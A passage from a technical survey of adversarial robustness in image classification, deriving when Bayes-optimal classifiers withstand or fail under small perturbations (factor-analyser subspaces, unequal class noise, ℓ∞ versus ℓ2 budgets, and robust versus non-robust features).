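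Whether 5σ counts as robust therefore depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the two mean images differ by a typical amount a in each coordinate. Then D is a√n, and the ratio of D/2 to the length of the noise is a/(2σ), which does not depend on n. If two faces differ by 0.2 per coordinate and the noise is 0.1, the attacker needs a perturbation as long as the noise itself. But if the means are only 10σ apart in 49,152 dimensions, a is about 0.045σ, and the classifier gets its accuracy by adding up weak evidence from thousands of coordinates. This also makes it fragile when the attacker's budget is in ℓ∞, as a later section shows. The result that robustness doesn't depend on dimension is about distances in units of σ, and doesn't settle whether a person would notice the change.

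### Classes that lie near flat surfaces

The images in a class hardly form a round cloud. Faces vary a great deal in some directions, such as lighting or pose, and very little in most others. For their second theorem, Richardson and Weiss use a mixture of factor analysers, a model that Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton described in 1996. A single factor analyser produces an input as

x = μ + Az + η.

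The vector z contains a few independent standard normal numbers, called factors. The matrix A turns them into changes to the whole input, and η is noise, independent across coordinates. The possible values of μ + Az form the component's subspace, a flat surface through μ, such as a line or a plane, with one dimension per factor. It need not pass through the origin. The singular values of A set how far the data spread along this subspace, and only the noise moves them off it. A mixture combines several such components, each with its own weight, and can cover a curved surface with flat patches.

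The model also needs far fewer parameters than an unrestricted Gaussian. A component with ten factors in 3,072 dimensions needs 33,747 parameters to describe its covariance, by the count in *Model-based Clustering using Automatic Differentiation* (2020), while an unrestricted covariance matrix of that size needs about 4.7 million.

Theorem 2 assumes that η has the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate and every component, and that all the matrices A have the same singular values. Let g be the gap, the smallest distance between any subspace of class 1 and any subspace of class 2. Under these assumptions, as σ shrinks to zero, the Bayes-optimal classifier withstands every perturbation smaller than g/2 at almost all points.

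### Why the rule becomes "choose the nearest subspace"

Start with one component per class. The density at x adds up the contributions of all factor values z that could have produced x. Everything involved is Gaussian, so this integral has an exact solution: the height of the integrand at its peak times a factor for its width. After multiplication by −2σ², and without the terms that are the same for both classes, the log density of class i becomes the score

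min over z of [ ‖x − μᵢ − Aᵢz‖² + σ²‖z‖² ] + σ² log det(I + AᵢᵀAᵢ/σ²).

The optimal classifier picks the class with the lower score. When the singular values are equal, the determinant term is the same for both classes and cancels. As σ shrinks, the σ²‖z‖² term vanishes too. (The published appendix mistakenly puts a minus sign before this term, but the error makes no difference in the limit.) The score then reduces to the smallest value of ‖x − μᵢ − Aᵢz‖² over all z, which is the squared distance from x to the subspace of class i. The classifier therefore picks the class whose subspace is nearest to x.

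The last step uses the same triangle-inequality argument as for separated supports. With very little noise, a point of class 1 is almost on its own subspace and at least about g from the other subspace, so it stays closer to its own subspace under any perturbation smaller than g/2.

In the limit, this is the nearest-data rule of the previous section, with the subspaces as supports. Without noise, many other rules would be equally accurate. Noise of equal size in both classes, however small, leaves only one optimal rule, with its boundary in the middle.

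The proof lets σ shrink while the number of dimensions stays fixed, so it doesn't show whether the result holds in high dimensions with a realistic amount of noise. With σ = 0.01 and 49,152 dimensions, the noise has length 2.2, which could easily exceed half the gap. But most of this noise doesn't affect the classification, because the part perpendicular to both subspaces and to the offset between them adds the same amount to both squared distances and cancels when they are compared. If each class has ten factors, at most eleven dimensions of noise can still bring a point closer to the other subspace, with a typical length of at most σ√11, or 0.033. The guarantee therefore shrinks from g/2 to about g/2 − 0.033, regardless of how many more dimensions the input has.

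Equal spread places the optimal boundary midway between the subspaces, so its robustness depends on the gap between them, which can be far smaller than the distance between the means. For example, two classes in the plane might have means at (0, 0) and (6, 0.2), both with standard deviation 1 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. The means are 6 apart, but the two horizontal lines along which the data spread are only 0.2 apart. The optimal boundary runs almost horizontally between these lines, about 0.11 from a typical point, so an attacker with a budget of 0.2 defeats it on practically every input. A rule that ignores the vertical coordinate has an ordinary error of 0.13%, compared with practically zero for the optimal rule, but its robust error at the same budget is only 0.26%.

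### Equal noise is necessary, equal singular values are not

The theorem holds without equal singular values, though assuming them shortens the proof. If the two classes have different singular values, the logarithms in the determinant term of the score above no longer cancel, but their difference approaches a constant as σ → 0. If the classes have different numbers of factors, the difference grows only as fast as log(1/σ). The score multiplies this difference by σ², so the product vanishes in both cases and the limit is still the nearest-subspace rule.

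The effect is also small before the limit. A difference of c between the two logarithms shifts the boundary by about σ²c/(2g). Suppose σ = 0.01, the gap g is 1, and one class spreads ten times as far as the other along each of ten directions. Then c is about 46 and the boundary moves by 0.0023, while a typical point is 0.5 from the boundary.

Unequal noise has a much larger effect, because the rule divides each squared distance by the noise variance of its class before comparing them. If σ₂ is ten times σ₁ and both shrink together, the boundary approaches the points where the distance to the second subspace is ten times the distance to the first, which is only one eleventh of the way across the gap. Points of the less noisy class then withstand perturbations up to about 9% of the gap, instead of 50%, even though the subspaces have not moved.

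A factor analyser can have more noise in some coordinates than in others. If this pattern is the same for both classes, one can rescale each coordinate by its noise level and then apply the theorem. In the original units, the guaranteed distance is at least g/2 times the ratio of the smallest noise level to the largest.

### From one component to many

For mixtures, the appendix of Richardson and Weiss adds two assumptions. The first is that the components within each class are so well separated that every data point clearly belongs to one of them. The second is that a perturbation smaller than g/2 does not change which component of a class is the most likely source of the point. The classifier then compares only one component from each class, so the proof for single components applies directly.

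Both assumptions are awkward for flat patches that cover a curved surface, because neighbouring patches have to meet somewhere, but in the limit the theorem holds without them. The log density of a mixture of K components exceeds that of its largest weighted term by at most log K. This difference and the logarithms of the weights both vanish in the limit after multiplication by σ², so the score of a class becomes the squared distance to the nearest of its subspaces. A perturbation may well move a point from one patch of its own class to another, but the distance to the nearest patch of a class still changes by at most the length of the perturbation, so the triangle inequality gives the same g/2.

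### When the subspaces meet

If a subspace of one class intersects a subspace of the other, the gap is zero and Theorem 2 gives no guarantee. Richardson and Weiss remark that two low-dimensional subspaces in a high-dimensional space will almost never intersect. This is true of randomly positioned subspaces, just as two random lines cross in a plane but not in three-dimensional space. But subspaces that don't intersect can still be close together, and in some models the subspaces have to intersect. For example, *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (Huang, Qiu and Calderbank, 2015) treats the mean as a nuisance and removes it, so all of its subspaces pass through the origin.

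A crossing affects only the data near it. If class 1 is standard normal along the horizontal axis and class 2 along the vertical axis, with vanishing noise, the nearest-subspace rule has its boundaries on the two diagonals. A point at position u on its axis is |u|/√2 away from them. The ordinary error tends to zero, but the robust error at a budget of 0.1 stays at about 11%. If the lines cross at only 10 degrees, the robust error is about 75%. More dimensions can help. When two ten-dimensional subspaces at right angles share only the origin, a point lies near the crossing only if all ten of its factors are close to zero, and the robust error at the same budget is below one in a trillion.

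Ordinary error also depends on whether the subspaces meet, but it still vanishes with the noise unless they overlap completely. *Compressive Classification of a Mixture of Gaussians* (Reboredo, Renna and colleagues, 2014) bounds the error of the optimal rule for classes with equal noise and arbitrary low-rank covariances. The bound falls exponentially in 1/σ² when the subspaces do not meet, but only as a power of σ² when they do. For subspaces of equal dimension, Huang and colleagues find that this power is half the number of dimensions that the subspaces do not share. If two classes with zero mean have the same subspace, the bound stops falling at a positive value.

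Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, allow exceptions to the strict gap. Suppose all but a share δ of each class's data lies in some region, and at most a share γ of it lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ at budget ε. In one of their examples, two classes are spread evenly over thin slabs of thickness e^(−α) that cross at right angles. In any number of dimensions, the bound is e^(−α)/2 + 2ε, which is just over 10% at a budget of 0.05.

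Even classes that lie in the same subspace can have a robust optimal classifier if they are far enough apart within it. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021) take two round Gaussians in k dimensions, with means ν and −ν and standard deviation 1, and embed both in n dimensions through the same matrix W. They prove that the boundary error of the optimal classifier vanishes as n grows if ε divided by the smallest singular value of W tends to zero. This follows from the effect of scale described in the first section. When W stretches all k directions equally and the variance per coordinate stays fixed, distances grow by a factor of √(n/k) while the attacker's budget ε stays the same. With ν of length 1 and ε = 1, raising n/k from 1 to 100 lowers the robust error from 50% to 18.4%, while the ordinary error stays at 15.9%.

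## Classes with unequal spread, where the optimal classifier is provably vulnerable

When two classes have the same amount of noise, the optimal boundary lies midway between them. Unequal noise moves it towards the less noisy class, and in the extreme case it lies so close that very small perturbations can push that class's points across it. Richardson and Weiss prove this when one class hardly varies in some direction and the other does vary in that direction.

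For equally common Gaussian classes with means μᵢ and covariance matrices Σᵢ, the optimal classifier picks the class with the lower score

(x − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − μᵢ) + log det Σᵢ.

*A Geometric Unification of Distributionally Robust Covariance Estimators* (2024) gives this rule with an extra term for unequal priors. The first part of the score measures distance from the class mean in units of the class's spread, so a shift that is small for a wide class can be very large for a narrow one.

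### The boundary in one dimension

Let both classes have mean 0, with standard deviations σ₁ = 0.01 and σ₂ = 1. Setting the two scores equal puts the boundary at

x = ±σ₁ √( 2 log(σ₂/σ₁) / (1 − σ₁²/σ₂²) ),

which is about ±0.030. The optimal rule assigns inputs between these two points to the narrow class and all others to the wide class. It gets 0.24% of the narrow class and 2.4% of the wide class wrong, for an ordinary error of 1.3%. Yet every narrow-class point that it classifies correctly lies inside the interval, so a change of about 0.030 is always enough to push it out.

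The next table varies the width of the narrow class and keeps the wide class as it is.

| σ₁ | Boundary | Ordinary error | Robust error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.216 | 10.1% | 24.8% |
| 0.01 | ±0.030 | 1.3% | 55.2% |
| 0.001 | ±0.0037 | 0.16% | 54.1% |

As σ₁ shrinks, the classes become easier to tell apart and the boundary moves closer to the narrow class. In the last two rows, the attacker defeats the rule on the whole narrow class and on 8 to 10% of the wide class.

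The classifier's change of answer is justified, because with σ₁ = 0.01, an input at 0.05 is about 2,700 times as likely to come from the wide class as from the narrow one. As in the striped example in the first section, the new answer is right for the input's new location.

### Lemma 1 and the evidence from other directions

Lemma 1 of Richardson and Weiss extends this to any number of dimensions. Both classes are Gaussian, and the covariance matrix of class 2 has full rank, so it varies in every direction. As the standard deviation of class 1 along its narrowest direction shrinks to zero, almost every point of class 1 becomes arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary.

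For the proof, write x as a pair (t, s), where t is the position along v and s holds all the other coordinates. Let t₁ and t₂ be the class means along v, and σ₂ the standard deviation of class 2 along v. A direction of least variance is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, so t and s are independent within class 1. The two densities are then equal where

(t − t₁)²/σ₁² − (t − t₂)²/σ₂² = 2 log(σ₂/σ₁) + 2[log p₁(s) − log p₂(s|t)].

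(In the published equation, the last bracket has the opposite sign and lacks the factor 2, which doesn't affect the limit.) As σ₁ shrinks, the first term on the left becomes huge unless t is very close to t₁, while the right-hand side grows only logarithmically. Both solutions therefore approach t₁, and their distance from it is roughly σ₁√(2 log(σ₂/σ₁)). The points of class 1 also lie within a few σ₁ of t₁, so a small step along v takes them across the boundary.

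One narrow direction is enough to make the optimal classifier vulnerable, however many other directions there are. Separating the means doesn't help much. In the one-dimensional example, moving the centre of the wide class from 0 to 5 only moves the boundary from 0.030 to about 0.058 on the side facing the wide class and 0.059 on the other side.

The lemma describes a limit, though, and the bracket in the equation can matter a great deal before that limit is reached. The bracket measures how strongly the other coordinates favour class 1. Suppose they are independent of t in both classes and make class 1 more probable by a factor of e^E. With equal means along v, the attacker must then move the input by about σ₁√(2 log(σ₂/σ₁) + 2E). For σ₁ = 0.01 and σ₂ = 1, this is 0.030 at E = 0, 0.14 at E = 100 and 0.45 at E = 1,000. An image has thousands of coordinates, so values of E in the hundreds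 are quite possible. A narrow direction makes the optimal classifier fragile only if σ₁ is small compared with 1/√E.

### Mixtures of Gaussians

Theorem 3 applies Lemma 1 to Gaussian mixtures. If every component of one class has a partner in the other class that satisfies the lemma's conditions, almost any point will be arbitrarily close to the boundary. If a point of the narrow class moves a small, fixed distance off all of that class's components, the density of the narrow class at the new position falls to zero as the components' noise shrinks, while the wide partner keeps the density of the other class above some positive value.

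The argument covers only points of the class with the narrow components. In the one-dimensional example, most points of the wide class are far from the boundary. The argument also requires every component of the vulnerable class to be narrow. If that class has a wide component too, an input pushed off a narrow component may land where the wide one is denser than anything in the other class, and the classifier's answer stays the same. In the asymmetric face dataset that Richardson and Weiss built to test the theorem, each class has one wide component, so the dataset meets the conditions only approximately.

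### A version without Gaussians

This vulnerability does not depend on the classes being Gaussian. In Lemma A.2 of Richardson and Weiss, each input is a set of features with finitely many levels, such as wavelet coefficients of an image rounded to 256 values. If the probability that one feature takes a particular level k in class 1 tends to 1, and every combination of features has positive probability in class 2, then almost every class-1 input is one level away from the optimal boundary.

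The proof changes that feature from k to a neighbouring level. The probability of the new input under class 1 is at most the probability that the feature takes the new level, which tends to zero. The new input's probability under class 2 is a fixed positive number, so class 2 is more probable sufficiently close to the limit.

Suppose a single feature equals 128 in 99.9% of class 1, with the remaining 0.1% spread evenly over the other 255 levels, and is uniform over all 256 levels in class 2. The optimal rule assigns level 128 to class 1 and every other level to class 2, with an error of about 0.25% on unperturbed inputs. At level 129, class 2 is about a thousand times more probable than class 1, so a change of one level fools the classifier on 99.9% of class 1.

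Evidence from other features weakens this result more than it weakens the Gaussian one. If the other features are independent of this one and favour class 1 by a factor of more than about a thousand, no change to this feature can flip the answer, because level 200 provides no more evidence than level 129. In the Gaussian case, an attacker can always get more evidence by moving further. Richardson and Weiss note that the attack works if the class-1 probability of the new level is much smaller than the smallest probability in the class-2 table. This condition is very demanding when there are many features, since even with ten features of 256 levels each, the smallest entry in the table is at most about 10⁻²⁴.

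### When both classes are thin but one is thinner

Lemma 1 keeps the wide class fixed while the other shrinks. For images, it is perhaps more natural to assume that both classes lie near low-dimensional subspaces, with different amounts of noise. The previous section gave the result for this case when the noise levels are in the ratio 1 to 10. It can be derived from the likelihood formula in the appendix of Richardson and Weiss, although they don't derive it themselves.

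With noise σᵢ in class i and n dimensions, the score of class i is

min over z of [ ‖x − μᵢ − Aᵢz‖²/σᵢ² + ‖z‖² ] + log det(I + AᵢᵀAᵢ/σᵢ²) + 2n log σᵢ.

Multiply both scores by σ₁² and let the two noise levels shrink at a fixed ratio. As with equal noise, only the squared distances survive in the limit. They are d₁² for class 1 and (σ₁/σ₂)²d₂² for class 2, where dᵢ is the distance from x to the subspace of class i. The boundary is therefore the set of points where

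d₁/d₂ = σ₁/σ₂.

The shortest line between the subspaces has length g, and the boundary crosses it at a distance of gσ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂) from the first subspace, dividing the gap in the ratio of the noise levels. If that ratio is 1 to 10, the distance is 9% of the gap, as in the previous section. Points of the noisier class are harder to attack, because an attacker has to move them across the other 91%.

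The attacker can also fool the classifier by moving a class-1 point *away* from class 2. If the point moves along the same line to a distance r beyond the first subspace, d₁ is r and d₂ is g + r, so the answer changes at r = g/9. The new input is further from both classes than the original, but the classifier assigns it to class 2 because it is too far out for class 1, which is less noisy.

In this setting, ignoring the noise levels and putting the boundary midway between the means makes the narrow class much more robust and barely reduces accuracy. Take two Gaussians on a line with means 1 apart and standard deviations 0.01 and 0.1. The optimal boundary between them is 0.093 from the narrow class's mean, and the Bayes error is below 10⁻¹⁹. Moving the boundary to the midpoint raises the error to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, about one mistake in seven million inputs, but a typical point of the narrow class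 is then still classified correctly after any change smaller than 0.5.

### A robust rule that is almost optimal

The same remedy can work when the means coincide. If both classes are round Gaussians around 0 in 100 dimensions, with standard deviations 0.01 and 1, the optimal boundary is a sphere. Its radius is √100 times the one-dimensional boundary distance, or about 0.30. A typical point of the narrow class is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 from the centre, and so about 0.2 from the boundary. A typical point of the wide class is 10 from the centre. A thick shell between the two classes contains almost no data, and the optimal boundary lies near its inner edge.

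Moving the boundary out to radius 3 lets a typical narrow-class point withstand changes up to about 2.9 instead of 0.2. The new rule also misclassifies wide-class points with a radius between 0.30 and 3, but these add less than 10⁻³³ to the ordinary error. The optimal rule has a much lower ordinary error, below 10⁻¹³¹, but no experiment could detect the difference. At a budget of 1, the optimal rule has a robust error of 50%, because it fails on practically the entire narrow class, while the rule with radius 3 has a robust error below 10⁻²².

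Lemma 1 therefore holds for the exact optimal rule in this example, but another rule with indistinguishable accuracy is very robust. The section on gaps between classes described regions without any data, where the ordinary error does not determine the decision. Here the density is positive everywhere and the optimal rule is unique, but its decision in the shell depends on which of two vanishingly small probabilities is larger.

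Random noise is almost as effective against this optimal rule as a deliberate attack. In 100 dimensions, a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the input, so one of length 0.29 moves a typical narrow-class point from radius 0.1 to radius 0.30. With equal spread, random noise could be more than forty times as long as a successful attack and still have no effect.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves that an accurate linear classifier cannot be robust when the class means are close together. Its upper bound on the robustness of a family of quadratic classifiers still allows them to be robust if the classes differ in their second moments (the average products of pairs of coordinates). In the paper's example of four-pixel images, a linear rule and a quadratic rule both classify every unperturbed image correctly.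 The linear rule uses a small brightness difference *a* and withstands changes of up to 2*a*, while the quadratic rule uses the orientation of a line and withstands changes of up to about 0.71, whatever *a* is. Because the quadratic bound is only an upper limit, it doesn't guarantee that a robust quadratic rule exists for other data.

### When moving the boundary is expensive

The remedy adds little error only if the wide class has little data near the narrow one. In the next table, the boundary is at radius 0.5 and the number of dimensions varies, again with standard deviations 0.01 and 1. Errors are probabilities.

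| Narrow directions | Optimal radius | Bayes error | Ordinary error at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.0005 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.068 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |

With one narrow direction, 38% of the wide class lies within 0.5 of the centre, and the new rule misclassifies all of those points. With ten narrow directions, the rule misclassifies a wide-class point only if it is close to zero in all ten at once, which almost never happens.

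Placing the class means far apart has the same effect, even with a single narrow direction. If the wide class is centred at 5, a threshold at 1 has an ordinary error of 0.0016%. At a perturbation budget of 0.5, its robust error is about 0.012%, while the optimal rule fails on half of all inputs.

A theorem in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) makes the condition exact for two equally common classes. If the attacker's budget is ε, the lowest possible robust error is half the largest share of one class that can be paired with an equal share of the other, with the two members of each pair at most 2ε apart. The error can't be lower, because the attacker can move both members of a pair to their midpoint, where any classifier must get one of them wrong. In the one-dimensional example with equal means and a budget of 0.1, about 18% of the wide class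 can be paired with points in the narrow class, so no rule has a robust error below 9%. In the 100-dimensional example, the classes are almost 10 apart, so hardly any points can be paired until the budget reaches nearly 5.

Frank gives the robust-optimal rule for one-dimensional Gaussians with equal means. It assigns the interval from −b to b to the narrow class, where b solves

p₁(b − ε) = p₂(b + ε).

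At ε = 0 this is the usual condition for the optimal boundary. For larger budgets it compares the outermost narrow-class point that the rule still protects with the outermost wide-class point that it gives up. At standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, Frank's formula leads to these values:

| Budget | b | Ordinary error | Robust error | Robust error of the Bayes-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.130 | 5.2% | 9.2% | 55% |
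| 0.5 | 0.532 | 20% | 35% | 70% |

The robust-optimal rule does much better under attack, but at a budget of 0.1 it makes four times as many mistakes on unperturbed inputs. The boundary can also move by more than the budget. For standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, a budget of 0.1 shifts it from 0.68 to 0.86. In Frank's other examples, the boundary stays within the budget of the Bayes-optimal one.

In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang and colleagues work out how far accepting more ordinary error can reduce robust error in the worst case over a much broader family of distributions. The inputs fill a cube, with a density between two positive constants, and the posterior probability of class 1 varies smoothly. In one instance of their theorem, with unlimited data and ignoring constant factors, a rule whose ordinary error is at most ε^1.5 above the Bayes error can still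 have a robust error about √ε above it. Raising the limit to ε^0.75 lowers this excess to ε^0.75, and raising it further doesn't help. At a perturbation budget of ε = 0.01, accepting about 3% more ordinary error, instead of 0.1%, cuts the excess robust error from 10% to 3%.

The worst cases contain many small patches in which the more probable class alternates. A classifier can keep both answers in a patch, which adds about ε in boundary error, or give the whole patch one answer and accept some ordinary mistakes. Here those mistakes add about the square of the patch's width, so using one answer reduces the total error only in patches narrower than about √ε. The added error is much larger than in the 100-dimensional example because a density bounded below leaves no nearly empty region into which the boundary could move.

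## Accuracy built from many weak features

When two Gaussian classes have the same spread in every direction and their means are far apart, fooling the optimal classifier takes a large ℓ2 change, but a very small ℓ∞ change can be enough.

Suppose inputs have 10,000 independent coordinates, each normal with standard deviation σ, and with mean 0.1σ in one class and −0.1σ in the other. Guessing the class from the sign of a single coordinate is wrong 46% of the time. The optimal rule uses the sign of the sum of all the coordinates. In the first class the sum has mean 1,000σ and standard deviation 100σ, so it falls below zero with probability Φ(−10), which is less than 10⁻²³.

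The class means are 20σ apart, so a typical input is 10σ from the boundary in the ℓ2 norm. An attacker can cover that distance by lowering every coordinate by 0.1σ, since 10,000 changes of 0.1σ have an ℓ2 norm of 10σ. This lowers the sum by 1,000σ, to about zero. The table shows what happens to an input at its class mean as coordinates are added.

| Coordinates | Ordinary error | ℓ2 change needed | ℓ∞ change needed |
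|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.1σ | 0.1σ |
| 100 | 16% | 1σ | 0.1σ |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 3.2σ | 0.1σ |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻²³ | 10σ | 0.1σ |

Adding coordinates improves accuracy and ℓ2 robustness, but it doesn't increase the ℓ∞ change needed to fool the classifier. With all 10,000 coordinates, the robust error is 2.3% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08σ and 97.7% at 0.12σ. No other rule would do much better, because at a budget of 0.1σ the attacker can move inputs from both classes to the same points. Every rule then has a robust error of at least 50%.

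### The distance to a linear boundary in each norm

A linear rule goes by the sign of a score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per coordinate. A change δ alters the score by w·δ. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker does best by changing every coordinate by the full ε, in the direction that its weight makes harmful. This moves the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or ε‖w‖₁. With an ℓ2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the movement to ε‖w‖₂, and a change along w reaches that limit. The distances to the boundary are therefore

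ℓ2 distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ and ℓ∞ distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

For a general ℓq norm, the divisor is the ℓq\* norm of w, where 1/q + 1/q\* = 1. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) states the condition for a successful attack in this form. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), the divisor is the largest absolute weight. In the example, this attacker needs a total change of 1,000σ, however it is spread.

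An input's ℓ2 distance to a linear rule's boundary is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times its ℓ∞ distance. This ratio is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and √n if all n weights have the same size. If a rule spreads its weight over 10,000 coordinates, an input can therefore be a hundred times closer to the boundary in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the example, accuracy and robustness do not conflict because the classifier has nothing more robust to rely on. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) add a more robust feature, x₁, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are independent normals with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

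Take p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The optimal rule goes by the sign of

x₁ · log(p/(1 − p)) + 2η(x₂ + … + x_{d+1}).

The first term is about ±2.9 and the second is typically about ±18, so the strong feature rarely decides the answer. Without an attack, the rule is right 99.95% of the time. If an attacker shifts each weak feature by 2η = 0.06 towards the other class, the second term changes sign and the rule's accuracy falls to about 0.6%. A rule that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time, both without an attack and under any attack with a perturbation budget below 1.

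Tsipras and colleagues prove that every accurate rule has this problem. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of at least 2η is at most

pδ / (1 − p).

For the proof, call an input matched if x₁ has the same sign as the class that produced the weak features, and mixed if the signs differ. Unperturbed inputs are matched with probability p. Let u be the classifier's error rate on matched inputs and v its error rate on mixed ones, each averaged over the two classes. The classifier's ordinary error is pu + (1 − p)v, which is at most δ.

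Now let the attacker shift every weak feature by 2η against the label. In class +1 the weak features then have mean −η, exactly as in class −1, so a matched input of class +1 looks just like a mixed input of class −1. The correct answer is still +1, and the classifier gives it exactly as often as it errs on mixed inputs of class −1. Averaged over the classes, it is therefore right on attacked matched inputs with probability v, and by the same argument on attacked mixed inputs with probability u. Its accuracy under this attack is pv + (1 − p)u. Since p is at least ½, 1 − p is at most p²/(1 − p), and so

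pv + (1 − p)u ≤ (p/(1 − p)) · [(1 − p)v + pu] ≤ pδ/(1 − p).

A better attack could only lower the accuracy further. For p = 0.95 the bound gives these limits:

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The rule that uses only x₁ attains the first row.

The proof makes no assumption about the form of the classifier, so the theorem covers linear rules, neural networks and the Bayes-optimal rule. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes it as a result over all linear classifiers, which is too narrow. That description does fit a second theorem in the paper that proves this one, about support vector machines, which are linear classifiers. In the second theorem, ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy,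 while adversarial training, which trains on worst-case perturbed inputs, makes both accuracies equal to p. Morris and colleagues prove that robust-optimal and Bayes-optimal boundaries stay close at small perturbation budgets, but they assume that the data have a density, which is impossible when x₁ takes only two values.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples. With the numbers above, a typical attacked input is millions of times more likely to come from the other class, so the optimal rule should change its answer. This objection, which is the problem of definition from the first section, matters less if a person can see x₁ but cannot perceive a shift of 0.06 in the other features.

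Yang and colleagues found that the classes in standard image datasets are separated, and they argue that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They accept that the full distributions may contain closer images from opposite classes, but expect these to be too rare to appear in a test set. However, the 10,000-coordinate example shows that a gap between samples doesn't rule out this kind of fragile accuracy. Among 100 million pairs of inputs from opposite classes, even the closest pair is almost certainly more than 4σ apart in ℓ∞, yet on fresh data every rule has a robust error of at least 50% against perturbations of up to 0.1σ.

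To look for the same pattern in real images, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. For Gaussian classes, Dobriban and colleagues find that the best linear rule against an ℓ∞ attacker drops weak features in the same way. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 raised a network's robust accuracy from 0% to 41.9% but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. With small training sets, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, particularly on handwritten digits, and the loss appeared only as the training sets grew. This would be expected if the network were giving up real information, though imperfect training could also explain it.

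### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues generalized this model into an account of adversarial examples. A feature is any function f that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, where y is the label, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of each input. A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary data, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

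In the 10,000-coordinate example, a single coordinate has a usefulness of about 0.1, while the average of all the coordinates has a usefulness of about 0.995. Both become non-robust once the ℓ∞ budget exceeds 0.1σ, so a non-robust feature can be an excellent predictor.

To show that such features exist in images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each image, they chose a target class at random, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it the target label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", with only an imperceptible perturbation linking it to that label. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled ones. Its accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

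If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned nothing from them about real images. Because the perturbed images might have contained a little visible information about the target class, a second version of the experiment assigned targets by a fixed rule, for example always relabelling one class as the next. The visible features then consistently indicated the wrong class, yet accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet.

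Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as the training image. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a partly robust classifier. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got the following accuracies.

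| Training images | Training method | Unperturbed | ℓ∞ budget 3/255 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original | Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Altered to match a robust network | Ordinary | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Altered to match an ordinary network | Ordinary | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The altered images improve robustness at the smaller budget, but almost none remains at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that these images still contain non-robust features, which classifiers learn again under ordinary training. They also repeated the mislabelling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones.

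The result extends to medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target version on five datasets and got better-than-chance accuracy on all of them, for example 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%. Adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points, but it usually improved accuracy on images degraded by blur, noise and similar corruptions, for example from 28% to 61% on retinal scans. Non-robust features that are useful for one distribution may stop being useful when the distribution changes.

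Even on the original distribution, a useful feature only has to be right more often than it is wrong. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet images. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of the images, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 4.3%. Filtering out fine detail made the ordinary network correct on up to 31.8% of the images that only the adversarially trained network had classified correctly, which suggests that fine detail had misled it there. The disagreement alone would not be evidence of this, because any two networks disagree on some images.

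*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features should count as useful if they don't also help with other kinds of learning. This is a fair question about representations, but a Bayes-optimal classifier has only one task, so any feature that helps predict the label is useful to it.

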